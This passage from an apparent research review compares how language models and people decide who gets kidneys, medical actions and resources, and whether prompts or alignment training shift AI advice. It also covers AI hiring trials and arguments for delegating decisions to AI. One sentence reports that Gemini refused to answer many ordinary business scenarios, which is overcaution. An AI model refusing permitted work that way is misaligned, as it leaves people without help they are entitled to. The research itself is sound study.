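A kidney can't be divided between patients, so the dispute is about who should have priority. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 to choose between pairs of patients, and compared their choices with those of people in earlier studies. When the patients differed in only one respect, the models mostly agreed with the human majority that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should come first. They were less consistent about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred patients who had fewer.

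Models differed more from people when considerations conflicted. People generally gave age more weight than drinking habits, but some combinations of heavy drinking and poor health could outweigh youth. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. In cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide opinion, the models leaned towards total benefit. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long each patient had waited.

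Answers also varied far more between people than between repeated runs of the same model. In one set of 14 cases, minority answers made up 17% of human responses, but only 0.2% to 6% of a model's responses over 60 runs, depending on the model. So chance can explain little of the disagreement between models here. When the researchers added a coin flip as an option, people chose it in most kinds of case, but the models very rarely did.

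*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite. It tested 12 models, some released in 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Seven were tested both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Two patients again need one kidney, but one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. People gave the kidney to the patient without this history 68% of the time and to the patient with it 3% of the time, and otherwise left the choice to chance. Most model configurations left it to chance in nearly every answer. On average, configurations with extended reasoning chose the patient without the history 9% of the time, compared with 25% for configurations without extended reasoning.

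Models and people held the patient about equally responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But models rated the unfairness of deciding on that basis at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout never chose at random and almost always picked the patient without the history. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to the patient with the history about 20% of the time.

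Differences between the patients may explain why models preferred a coin flip in Hosseini and colleagues' study but avoided it in Dickerson and colleagues'. Hosseini and colleagues point out that their two patients were otherwise identical, with the medical effects of the behaviour set equal. Leaving the choice to chance therefore didn't reduce the expected benefit. Dickerson and colleagues' patients differed in age or health, so a coin flip might have saved fewer years of life. The wording doesn't explain the different results, because Hosseini and colleagues got the same result when they called the third option flipping a coin.

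A further experiment gives this explanation some support. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the test with hip replacements. Smoking makes recovery from this operation harder, so the choice of patient could affect the benefit. The models favoured the non-smoker 23% of the time on average, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer treatment. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning went from always choosing at random to favouring the non-smoker in 85% of its answers. But a few models accounted for most of the rise, which was not statistically significant overall.

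The models' answers also depended more than people's on whether the patient could have known the risks. Among configurations without extended reasoning, the share choosing the other patient fell from 37% when the patient had known the risks to 13% when the patient had no way of finding out. People's answers barely changed. When the patient had received false reassurance, the models were about as lenient as when the patient had no access to information, and it made almost no difference whether the reassurance came from a person or an AI system.

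Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 208 medical cases that each ended with a choice between two defensible actions. The models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers linked each action to one of four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's own decisions, doing the patient good, avoiding harm, and justice in sharing scarce resources. When justice was one of the two principles, the models chose it from 57% of the time (Qwen3-14B) to 70% of the time (DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B). Equal distribution was the most common kind of justice among these choices, ahead of priority for the neediest.

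This result shows a tendency to favour the wider group over the individual patient, but it doesn't show that the models prefer equality to efficiency. The paper's subtitle describes the result as putting equal distribution before patient benefit, but one of the paper's examples of equal distribution is whether a $2 million-a-year treatment is justifiable when it uses so much of a limited budget. Someone who cared only about total benefit might also refuse that treatment, since the money could help many other patients. The figures include no human comparison, so it is unclear whether doctors or patients would have chosen differently.

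The models' answers varied with who had the final say. For the GPT models, the odds of choosing the action that respected the patient's decision were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. Some of this difference may be due to the cases themselves, because respecting the patient's decision usually conflicted with justice when a committee decided but rarely did when an individual decided. Of the GPT models' 357 answers to cases involving justice, 324 concerned committees and only 6 concerned individuals. Zhao and colleagues accept that they therefore can't say how the decision maker affects choices of justice.

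### Reporting a colleague

INSEAD Knowledge describes a workplace test in which eight AI models each had to recommend either an informal approach or a formal report when a colleague might be impaired. The dilemma sets the safety of patients, passengers or customers against considerate treatment of the colleague. The researchers placed it in healthcare, aviation, finance, law and other settings, and varied the danger, the evidence and the duty to report.

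The article describes four models. ChatGPT presented a formal report as a routine part of company policy. Gemini stressed openness and workplace culture when the stakes were low, but moved sharply towards formal intervention as the danger grew. DeepSeek focused on liability and fitness for duty. Mistral in its standard mode never recommended a formal report, even when patients or air passengers might be at risk. In its thinking mode, however, Mistral switched to recommending immediate escalation in a high-risk aviation case. Gemini made a similar switch in some settings.

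Across the models, the risk of physical harm affected the advice most. The models recommended formal reports much more often in aviation and healthcare than in finance or law, even where the consequences for the organisation were just as serious. At a given level of risk, an explicit duty to report made little difference. That should worry managers who have such a duty, because they could break a rule by following advice that sounds sensible. The article includes no escalation rates and no comparison with what human managers would have recommended, so the size of these differences remains unclear.

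### Why some studies find efficiency and others fairness

The studies of allocation differ in the model's role and in the choices open to it.

| Study | Role | Choice | Main tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Planner | Who gets each task | Less equal than chance |
| Hosseini and Khanna | Planner | Devise the fairest division | Rarely equal, often envy-free |
| Hosseini and Khanna | Planner | Pick the fairest from a list | Equal (two models) |
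| Han and colleagues | Party | Accept a share, or swap | Stricter than people on accepting, similar on swapping |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Planner | Patients who differ in several ways | Years gained count for more; coin rarely used |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Planner | Patients who differ only in past behaviour | Equal chances |
| Zhao and colleagues | Decision maker in the case | One of two medical actions | Wider group over single patient |

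The difference between these results probably depends largely on how much total benefit is lost by treating people equally. In Shi and colleagues' simulation, spreading work beyond the best residents usually reduced output, and the models spread it less than random assignment would have. When two patients would benefit equally, a random choice between them loses no benefit, and most models chose that option. An adviser that mainly sought the greatest total benefit and used fairness to break ties would produce both results. To test this explanation, researchers would need to increase the loss from equal treatment step by step within a single case and record where each model changes its recommendation.

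The model's role matters because a planner who insists on equality asks other people to give something up, while a party who insists on it often stands to gain. A model can therefore reject an unequal share for itself but accept inequality between others. The council's director wants a planner, so the studies of planners are more relevant to her. If each district used its own AI model to bargain for carers, the findings on the pirates would be more relevant.

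A model's skill also affects what looks like its preference. To write a rota for the carers, a model has to devise a division itself, as in Hosseini and Khanna's harder task, whereas to choose between Plans A, B and C it only has to pick from a list. The same model might pick Plan C from the list but write a rota that favours the town because it failed to find an equal one.

An AI adviser's stated principles only weakly predict its allocations. The models in the work simulation had instructions to be fair and could see the Gini coefficient after every step, but they still concentrated the work. In the kidney cases, the models' statements did match their choices: they called it unfair to penalise past behaviour and mostly refused to do so. A model has more room to depart from its stated view over a hundred small assignments than in a single choice between two patients.

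More reasoning doesn't have a uniform effect either. Cutting reasoning short made most allocators distribute less equally, and extended reasoning made models, if anything, more likely to favour random choice between patients. But the models that reason most aren't always the most egalitarian. GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had the lowest fairness figure of the 20 allocators. The effect of changing one model's reasoning setting therefore can't predict how different models will compare.

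### Human answers as a yardstick

Most of these researchers measure how far models' answers are from people's, but people's answers aren't a standard of correctness. Almost 30% of the people in the kidney cases wanted to leave the choice to chance. Most people in those cases gave nearly the same answers whether or not the patient could have known the risks, and anyone who thinks that blame requires knowledge will find the models' answers better on this point. Hosseini and colleagues say that there is no consensus in favour of allocating by past behaviour. The people in these comparisons were also mostly from Western countries (mainly the United States and Canada in the pirate study), and the models might have been closer to, or further from, a sample from elsewhere.

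The difference between models' and people's judgments matters more when an organisation wants a model to stand in for the people its decisions affect. Han and colleagues argue that exactly fair divisions often don't exist, so a model that is strict about fairness may reject a compromise that the people themselves would have accepted. Newer or larger models don't necessarily represent people better. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the person it was matched with 61% of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4 did so 67% of the time.

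Further training on human answers has had mixed success. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on the choices of 132 people. The best, Qwen3-14B, went from predicting 58% of those people's later choices to 77%. The trained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a definite choice. When Han and colleagues tried something similar, Phi-4 learned mainly to repeat the most common answer, and Gemma 3's accuracy on the swapping questions fell by more than 40%.

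It is also uncertain how well answers to short test cases predict the advice a manager would get. Zhao and colleagues allowed only single-letter answers, with no explanation. A real user can ask what the model has assumed, add facts, reject both options or ask for the case against the recommendation. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that such a conversation might move a model closer to human views or further from them. Shi and colleagues' simulation ran for about a hundred rounds, which is closer to continuing use, but its residents were simulated and had no way to complain about the mayor.

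## Why AI models give different advice

Three AI models can recommend three different plans for the same home-care budget for several reasons. Their answers may differ by chance, because each model generates text partly at random, or the wording of the question may have favoured one plan. The models may have been running in different modes or versions, or their vendors may have trained them towards different values. The director can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time.

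| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ask one model the identical question 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and count the answers |
| Wording and context | Reorder and rename the plans, or rewrite the description without changing a fact, and count again |
| Settings or version | Put the same saved questions to the model in another mode, or after an update |
| Training | Put the same questions to models from several vendors, with settings as alike as possible |

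Sampling can cause a lot of disagreement. The model in the earlier illustration recommends Plan A with a probability of 55%. If the director asked two copies of it once each, they would agree only 43.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.35² + 0.10²). Asking 20 times gives a better estimate of the model's probabilities, but the standard error is still about 11 percentage points. So if one model recommends Plan A 11 times out of 20 and another does so 13 times, the difference may be due to sampling alone. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the draws are, to near zero would make the model in the illustration recommend Plan A almost every time and hide how close the choice was.

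An adviser that ignores the facts would pass the wording test, because its answer would never change. The director should therefore also change a relevant fact, such as the number of rural clients who live alone, and check that the advice changes.

Differences in settings and versions are easy to overlook. A vendor can update a model without changing its name, and a change of mode can reverse the advice, as it did for Mistral in INSEAD's test. An organisation that keeps a dated record of questions and answers can at least see when the advice changed.

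Training is the hardest cause to isolate. A lasting difference between two vendors' models could come from the text they learned from, from alignment training, or from hidden instructions that a vendor places before the user's question. Researchers need versions of the same model from before and after alignment training to isolate its effect. Vendors of closed commercial models rarely release the earlier version, but Meta released both for Llama 3.1.

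### How far a prompt can move the advice

In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements argues that vendors limit what an organisation can get a model to recommend, and that better prompts can't remove the limit. Park used the two Llama models to study this.

The argument starts from a model's default, meaning how often it gives each answer when the question is neutral. Call these probabilities *p*₀. A different prompt produces different probabilities, *p*. The behavioural feasible set contains every *p* that is close enough to the default:

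*D*(*p* ‖ *p*₀) = Σ *p*(*a*) · ln[*p*(*a*) / *p*₀(*a*)] ≤ κ.

Here *a* ranges over the possible answers, and κ is a "deviation budget" that may vary between situations. Park assumes that the vendor's choices largely determine κ. An organisation's prompts can move the model within the set but can't enlarge it.

The distance *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. For each answer, it takes the logarithm, to base *e*, of the new probability divided by the default probability. It then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. The result is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of *e*, or about 2.72.

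Suppose there are two options and the model chooses B by default with probability *p*₀. The advice reverses when the probability of B drops below one half. The budget must therefore be at least large enough to reach an even split, and the formula for that threshold reduces to

κ_rev = ½ · ln[1 / (4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))].

If a model chooses option B 90% of the time by default, an even split makes option A five times as common as before and option B five-ninths as common. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.61 and −0.59, and their average, 0.51 nats, is the threshold. The threshold rises to 1.61 nats at a default of 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Reversing a model's answer therefore takes a much larger budget when the model almost always gives that answer.

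Park tested this with 20 business scenarios about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, autonomy and the welfare of third parties. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to continue production and monitor the contamination, and option B is to halt production and find the source. In every scenario, option B matched values that vendors publicly aim for, while option A served an ordinary business aim.

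Each model was given every scenario under four conditions. One was neutral, and the others added that shareholders were demanding immediate cost cuts, that bankruptcy was likely within months, or that competitors had already chosen option A. Park collected 50 one-letter answers per scenario and condition, or 4,000 per model. The table covers only scenarios where at least half the neutral answers were B. A reversal means that fewer than half were B under pressure.

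| Model | Scenarios | B when neutral | B under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 | 58% | 43% | 66.7% (20 of 30) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 | 92% | 82% | 8.8% (5 of 57) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 100% | 74% | 25.0% (15 of 60) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 98% | 1.7% (1 of 60) |

Park concludes that alignment training makes a model much less able to shift its recommendation. The Llama pair does show that this training changed the default. Over all 20 scenarios, the share of neutral answers choosing B rose from 49% to 89%. (The training also taught the model to follow instructions, so values may not explain the whole change.)

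But it is less clear that the training made the model harder to sway. Pressure lowered the average share of answers choosing B by 15 points before the training (from 58% to 43%) and by 10 points after it (from 92% to 82%). On Park's own measure, these drops are nearly equal, both about 0.05 nats. The untrained model reversed more often largely because it started close to 50%. With 50 answers per condition, chance can easily move a result by 7 points, so some of those reversals may be due to chance.

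Park recommends using the threshold to predict whether a model can change its advice. It sorts the trained Llama's scenarios roughly as expected, since none of the nine with the highest thresholds reversed, but it can't distinguish between two of the commercial models. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both chose B in all 1,000 neutral answers, so the formula gives them the same threshold. Yet GPT-5 mini reversed 15 times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, and in five cases it went from always choosing B to never choosing it. An organisation would therefore have to test directly how a model responds to pressure.

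The design also limits what anyone can conclude about prompting. A sentence about impatient shareholders is a much weaker instruction than a written policy with reasons, examples and legal duties. The models were small or cheap, and much weaker than the strongest now available. Option B was always listed second, so a model's habit of picking the second option would look like a preference based on values. Park also left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the scenarios.

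### Rigid or reliable?

A low reversal rate could be a merit. Contaminated food is just as dangerous when a company is close to bankruptcy, and an adviser that dropped its safety advice whenever money was short would be of little use. Neither GPT-5 mini nor Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its advice in any scenario about physical safety or honesty, and many boards would want that consistency.

The fairness scenarios are harder to judge. In one, a credit-scoring model predicts well but disadvantages applicants from regions with little past access to finance. With neutral wording, both commercial models always recommended adjusting it, even if its performance fell somewhat. When the company faced bankruptcy, Claude Haiku 4.5 still always recommended this, but GPT-5 mini did so in only 14% of its answers. The crisis affects what the company can afford but not whether the applicants are treated fairly,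 so neither model is obviously wrong. A lender facing bankruptcy would usually get different advice depending on which model it used.

Pressure alone can't show whether an adviser is reliable or rigid. A better test would add a fact that changes which option is right, such as a finding that a faulty instrument had caused the contamination readings. A reliable adviser would then recommend continuing production, whereas a rigid one would still recommend halting it. Park's scenarios include no such change. The council's director could first tell the model that the rural waiting times were wrong, which should affect its advice, and then, separately, that the council's leader is impatient, which should not.

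Some models may also change their answers too easily. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in answers from three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote nine versions of each of four dilemmas, three appealing to duties, three to consequences and three to good character. Human annotators and AI software turned the answers into logical statements, and the researchers compared the answers within each group of three versions.

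They report contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons. That figure comes from 7 of 9 pairs of answers to a single dilemma, about lying to a dying mother with dementia, when the wording appealed to duties. Over all the dilemmas, their detailed results show contradictions in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%. In the dilemma most like the council's, about whether a library service should expand its busy branches or spread its money across the smaller ones, the models contradicted themselves in only 1 of 27 pairs.

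Not all of these contradictions show incoherence, because the versions differ in their factual claims as well as their style. In one version of the library dilemma, smaller branches would bring enormous benefits to people with no alternative. In another, spreading the money evenly would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total use. A sensible adviser could answer these differently. Nokhiz and colleagues also collected only one answer per version from each model, so chance may account for some of the differences.

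The study is more useful as a warning about leading questions. A councillor from the town and another from the countryside could each describe the home-care plans in their own way and get an AI recommendation in their favour. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* that a model's priorities among values shift with context and can even be circular, such as when it ranks honesty above kindness, kindness above loyalty and loyalty above honesty.

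### Whose interests come first

Park also asked the two Llama models to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, such as cutting costs or moving a factory. Each group made a short request. In the cost-cutting decision, for example, shareholders wanted aggressive cuts and employees wanted no layoffs. Each model gave 400 rankings.

Before alignment training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, the figures were 28% and 42%. The training changed which group most often came first, but the rankings remained almost as lopsided. Park measured this by giving each group five points for first place down to one for last, turning the points into shares, and adding up how far the shares were from equal. A model that gave the same ranking every time would score 0.40. Llama scored 0.32 before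 training and 0.30 after.

This is good evidence that alignment training can change value judgements, because the two models had the same first stage of training. However, Park never asked the models to use a ranking other than the default, so the study doesn't show that an organisation has to accept the default.

The order of priorities also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski gave the same trained version of Llama a different task. The model chose among options for a simulated firm's wages, prices or contributions to society, with a figure for what each group would gain. The researchers estimated from 1,000 choices how much weight the model gave each group's welfare. Employees came first with 0.38, followed by shareholders with 0.34, society with 0.15 and consumers with 0.13, although customers had most often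 topped Park's rankings. Organisations that want to know a model's priorities should therefore test it on decisions like their own.

### Changing a model's values within an organisation

Foster and Rawski then tried to change these weights by prompting the model. When they described the firm as profit-maximising, the weight on shareholders rose from 0.34 to 0.57, and the weights on consumers and society fell almost to zero. But the weight on employees was 0.41, slightly higher than before, although the researchers describe this as a fall in their text. When they described the firm as a non-profit, shareholders still had a weight of 0.30. The prompts shifted the model only partly towards the stated objective, which gives some support to Park's idea of a limit.

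Their estimates can be compared with Atkinson's inequality aversion, *e*. Foster and Rawski assume that the model ranks options by

*U* = (Σ θᵢ*W*ᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *W*ᵢ is the welfare of group *i*, θᵢ is its weight, and ρ plays the part of 1 − *e*. Without a description of the firm, ρ was 0.79, so *e* was about 0.2. When the prompt asked for a balance between all the groups, *e* rose to about 0.56, with a margin of error from 0.39 to 0.73. In the council example, the best plan changes from Plan A to Plan B at 0.54. If the same shift occurred there, a sentence about the council's aims could be enough to change the recommended plan.

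An organisation with access to a model's internal parameters can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Foster and Rawski chose weights for three kinds of firm, worked out the best option in 10,000 scenarios for each, and trained a separate copy of Llama to favour those options over others. They report that this significantly improved the models' consistency and their fit with each firm's objectives. The task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers could state the right weights exactly. A council that has never decided how much weight to give its worst-off clients could not train a model this way.

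Fine-tuning can also change more than the organisation intends. Foster told Ivey Business School that altering how a model treats profit can alter how it treats people too. He recommends keeping an unmodified copy for comparison and watching for changes outside the task.

Past decisions are another possible guide. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, took 1,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial and estimated how much weight the court gave to each of 45 features, such as delay or access to a lawyer. They did the same for ten AI models and compared each model's weights with the court's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). OpenAI models had both the highest score (0.84, GPT-5.4-mini) and the lowest (−0.21, GPT-5.4-nano), so choosing a vendor doesn't determine which values an organisation gets.

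A detailed prompt can sometimes change a model's judgement a great deal. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's score by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68. The method worked much less well on old German credit decisions, where no model's score rose above 0.21. A closer match to those decisions wouldn't necessarily have been an improvement, since the lender gave weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status.

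Agreement with the organisation isn't always the right aim, either. In *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) argue that firms should choose an assistant's perspective deliberately, and describe three options. A supportive assistant reinforces the firm's mission, an adversarial one tests it for weaknesses, and a diverse one brings in the views of other people the firm affects. If the council favoured Plan A, the supportive assistant might explain how to carry it out, the adversarial one might argue against it, and the diverse one might describe it from a rural client's point of view. The supportive assistant is the most likely of the three to repeat the mistakes of the organisation's leaders back to them.

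### When equally accurate scoring models disagree

Scoring models can also disagree, even though they only predict. Suppose the council tests two models that predict whether a client will be admitted to hospital, and each is correct for 90 clients in 100. If they are wrong about different clients, they disagree about 20 of the 100, and each is correct for 10 of those 20. Overall accuracy gives the council no reason to prefer either model, but the choice determines which clients get extra help.

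*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) calls this predictive multiplicity and proposes two measures of it among models that are almost equally accurate. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of the alternative models. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the organisation switched to a single alternative. In the council's example, both are 20% because there are only two models. With more models, ambiguity can be much higher, because each alternative may change the predictions for different people.

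The available data can't settle this factual disagreement in advance. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, see an opportunity in it, because an organisation can choose the fairest of several equally accurate models. The council could pick the one that misses fewer rural clients. They also point out a difficulty, since a client who is refused help can ask why the council used this model when an equally accurate one would have given her a place.

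Weller and Barkett's 2026 credit test shows a similar problem with language models. Five models judged the same 600 applicants, half of whom the lender had rated good risks. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, so the two disagreed about at least 375 people. Their decisions matched the lender's ratings 52.5% and 48.3% of the time, respectively. A lender that compared only these accuracy figures would have missed that DeepSeek-v3.2 rejected nearly everyone. Because guessing would match about 50% of the ratings, this disagreement is weaker evidence of multiplicity than one between two good models would be. A simple statistical model built from the lender's own decisions reached 71.5%.

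## The case for AI advice

One argument for AI advice starts from the fact that AI models disagree with one another no differently from the officials who would otherwise decide without them. Other arguments are that AI advice brings in options nobody had time to think of, that it improves measurable results, and that some organisations would do better still if they let the AI system decide.

### Treating like cases alike

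Suppose two people with the same needs apply to the council for home care. One assessor awards the first applicant 13 hours a week, and a colleague awards the second 7. Neither applicant chose their assessor, so the council would struggle to justify the difference to the one who got less. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, and distinguish it from bias, which is an average error in one direction.

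The argument from noise to AI advice has four premises:

1. Officials' decisions vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the case.
2. Fairness requires treating like cases alike.
3. An AI adviser gives like cases the same advice.
4. Officials who get the same advice will decide more alike.

If all four are true, AI advice makes decisions fairer in the sense of equal treatment, whether or not it makes people's shares more equal.

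Some variation between officials reflects what they know about a case. An assessor who visits a client at home may notice that she can no longer climb the stairs, even though the form doesn't mention it. To separate noise from this kind of knowledge, the council could give ten assessors the same written file and compare their awards. Noise is easier to measure than bias because this test doesn't require knowing the right award.

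Whether an AI adviser is more consistent than people depends on how officials use it. In Dickerson and colleagues' kidney cases, each model's answers varied far less than people's, but the model got the same wording every time. Assessors describe clients in their own words, and a change of wording or mode can change a model's advice. For consistent advice, the council would need one model, one version and one standard form. A printed table of hours would be just as consistent and much cheaper. Unlike the table, an AI adviser can take account of facts that no box on the form covers, but assessors would have to describe those facts in their own words, which would bring back some of the inconsistency.

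A consistent adviser can also be consistently wrong. A standard formula shows how the two kinds of error compare:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose the right award for one kind of client is 10 hours. The assessors average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, so their mean squared error is 0² + 3² = 9. An AI adviser that always recommends 8 hours has a mean squared error of 4, and one that always recommends 6 has a mean squared error of 16. By this measure, an AI adviser that always gives the same recommendation is better than the assessors if that recommendation is less than 3 hours from the right award.

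The formula does not account for which clients the errors affect. An adviser that recommends 2 hours too few for every rural client and 2 too many for every client in the town also has an error of 4. The assessors make mistakes at random, so a client who asks for a second assessment may do better, whereas the AI adviser's mistakes affect the same district every year and a second assessment would repeat them.

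Supporters can reply that human assessors have biases too, and that a consistent error is easier to correct. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on AI assessment of job applicants, reports evidence of several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments but not in the AI's. Once an audit finds the rural shortfall, one change to the adviser's instructions may remove it for everyone, whereas the council would have to retrain its human assessors one by one.

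This reply works when later evidence, such as falls and hospital admissions, can show what the right award was. It doesn't work when people disagree about how much priority rural clients deserve, because they have no agreed answer against which to measure the bias. A consistent adviser would still stop awards from depending on which assessor a client gets. But it would apply one disputed view to every client, so it matters who chose that view and what authority they had to choose it.

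### More options, and more of the people affected

Decision makers rarely have time to look for many options beyond those they already have. A model can suggest a dozen more in a minute, and can point out people affected by the decision whom the user's description left out. If some of these options are better and the decision maker can recognise them, she will decide better than she would have alone.

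In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can produce such options. They assembled 307 two-option dilemmas, some drawn from film plots and others from situations that AI systems might face, and added two more options to each. One was a compromise, which keeps an important aim from each side. The other was a reframing, which changes the conflict by introducing a new principle, an affected group nobody had mentioned, or a different period or institution. In the council's case, a compromise might be to follow Plan A but guarantee a minimum number of hours to rural clients who live alone. A reframing might be to consider whether the council could pay the relatives who wash and dress clients when no carer comes.

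In about 60% of the dilemmas, the participants' collective choice was one of the new options. A choice between two plans may therefore leave out what most people would have preferred.

Choi and colleagues had evaluators judge pairs of alternatives written by people and by three models. The human authors were graduate students or held graduate degrees. The figures show how often each author's alternative won, so 50% is about average.

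| Author | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframing, overall | Reframing, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 33% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | **68%** | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 57% | 55% | **59%** |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57% | **60%** | 54% | 34% |

The models won easily overall, but their lead shrank or disappeared when evaluators judged whether a reframing would work in practice. GPT-5's reframings were the most popular but seemed hardly more feasible than people's. The evaluators judged only short texts, and nobody carried out any of the proposals. The human writers were not managers writing about their own organisations. The manager of a rural home-care service might know that hardly anyone in the district wants to work as a carer, which would rule out an option that otherwise looks excellent.

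More options also take more attention, which was already scarce. A director who gets twelve new plans and has an afternoon to check them may understand none of them well. But checking a plan can take little effort compared with what the plan might gain. A few calls to recruiters would show whether the council could hire the rural carers that Plan D relies on. The director could ask for only two or three additional plans, each with the fact that would rule it out.

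A model that helps to add options may be poor at choosing among them. Choi and colleagues found that, across 15 models, the models chose one of the two added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. Human participants did so 60% and 62% of the time. The two sets of options were written for different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. If the tendency is real, though, a council that asks one model to write plans and another to choose between them will tend to pass over its own staff's ideas.

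### Better results

If AI advice improves decisions, organisations that use it should get better results. Comparing users with non-users can't show whether the advice helped, because well-run organisations may be quicker to adopt AI. A few researchers have therefore run field experiments in which they choose at random who gets the AI.

The largest of these studies looked at job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel worked with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. After an initial screening, applicants were randomly assigned to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent that used the same interview guide, or a choice between the two. They then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter always reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.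 The main comparison between AI and human interviewers covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by people (9.73% compared with 8.70%). They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later.

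The increase in offers may just reflect leniency, since recruiters gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed than to people they had interviewed themselves. In that case the extra recruits should have been weaker. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start work and 6% more likely to be employed after a month. Since the two increases are the same size, the AI interviews seem to have made people more likely to start the job, but not to stay longer once they had started. In the later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired, although the productivity records do not cover all of them.

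The later version attributes the gains largely to less noise. Recruiters each interview in their own way, so some of the difference between two applicants' interviews comes from the recruiters. The AI interviewed more consistently but still responded to what each applicant said. This evidence from real decisions gives some support to the argument about like cases. On one measure of thoroughness, however, the difference was small, with 42% of the AI's interviews counted as comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'. In a survey of applicants, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people.

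The experiment is only indirect evidence for AI advice, because the AI collected information and recommended nobody. In addition, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the voice agent had technical trouble in 7% of cases. All the results come from one recruitment company and one kind of job. Jabarian, who took an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study, cautions in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that today's voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. The same article reports that about 60% of PSG's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse, so asking experienced staff cannot replace a trial.

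Better average results can leave some people worse off. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which describes a follow-up study, reports that offering this choice benefits firms and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones.

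In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested AI business advice in a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. They gave a random selection of the entrepreneurs access to an assistant that ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. They could not detect an average effect on revenues or profits. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

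In Kenya, similar AI advice widened the gap between stronger and weaker businesses. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions each group put into practice, not from their questions or the advice they got. This is a problem for the claim that shared advice makes decisions more alike. A newer model might make fewer bad suggestions, but anyone who gets several plausible ones still has to choose, and the people who most need help may be the worst at choosing.

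### Letting the AI system decide

If people choose badly among an AI adviser's suggestions, an organisation could let the AI system decide instead. The case for delegation rests on three claims. The AI system alone does better than the person alone. A person who can overrule it rejects enough good recommendations to lose some of that advantage. And the organisation can tell beforehand which of the two is better at the task.

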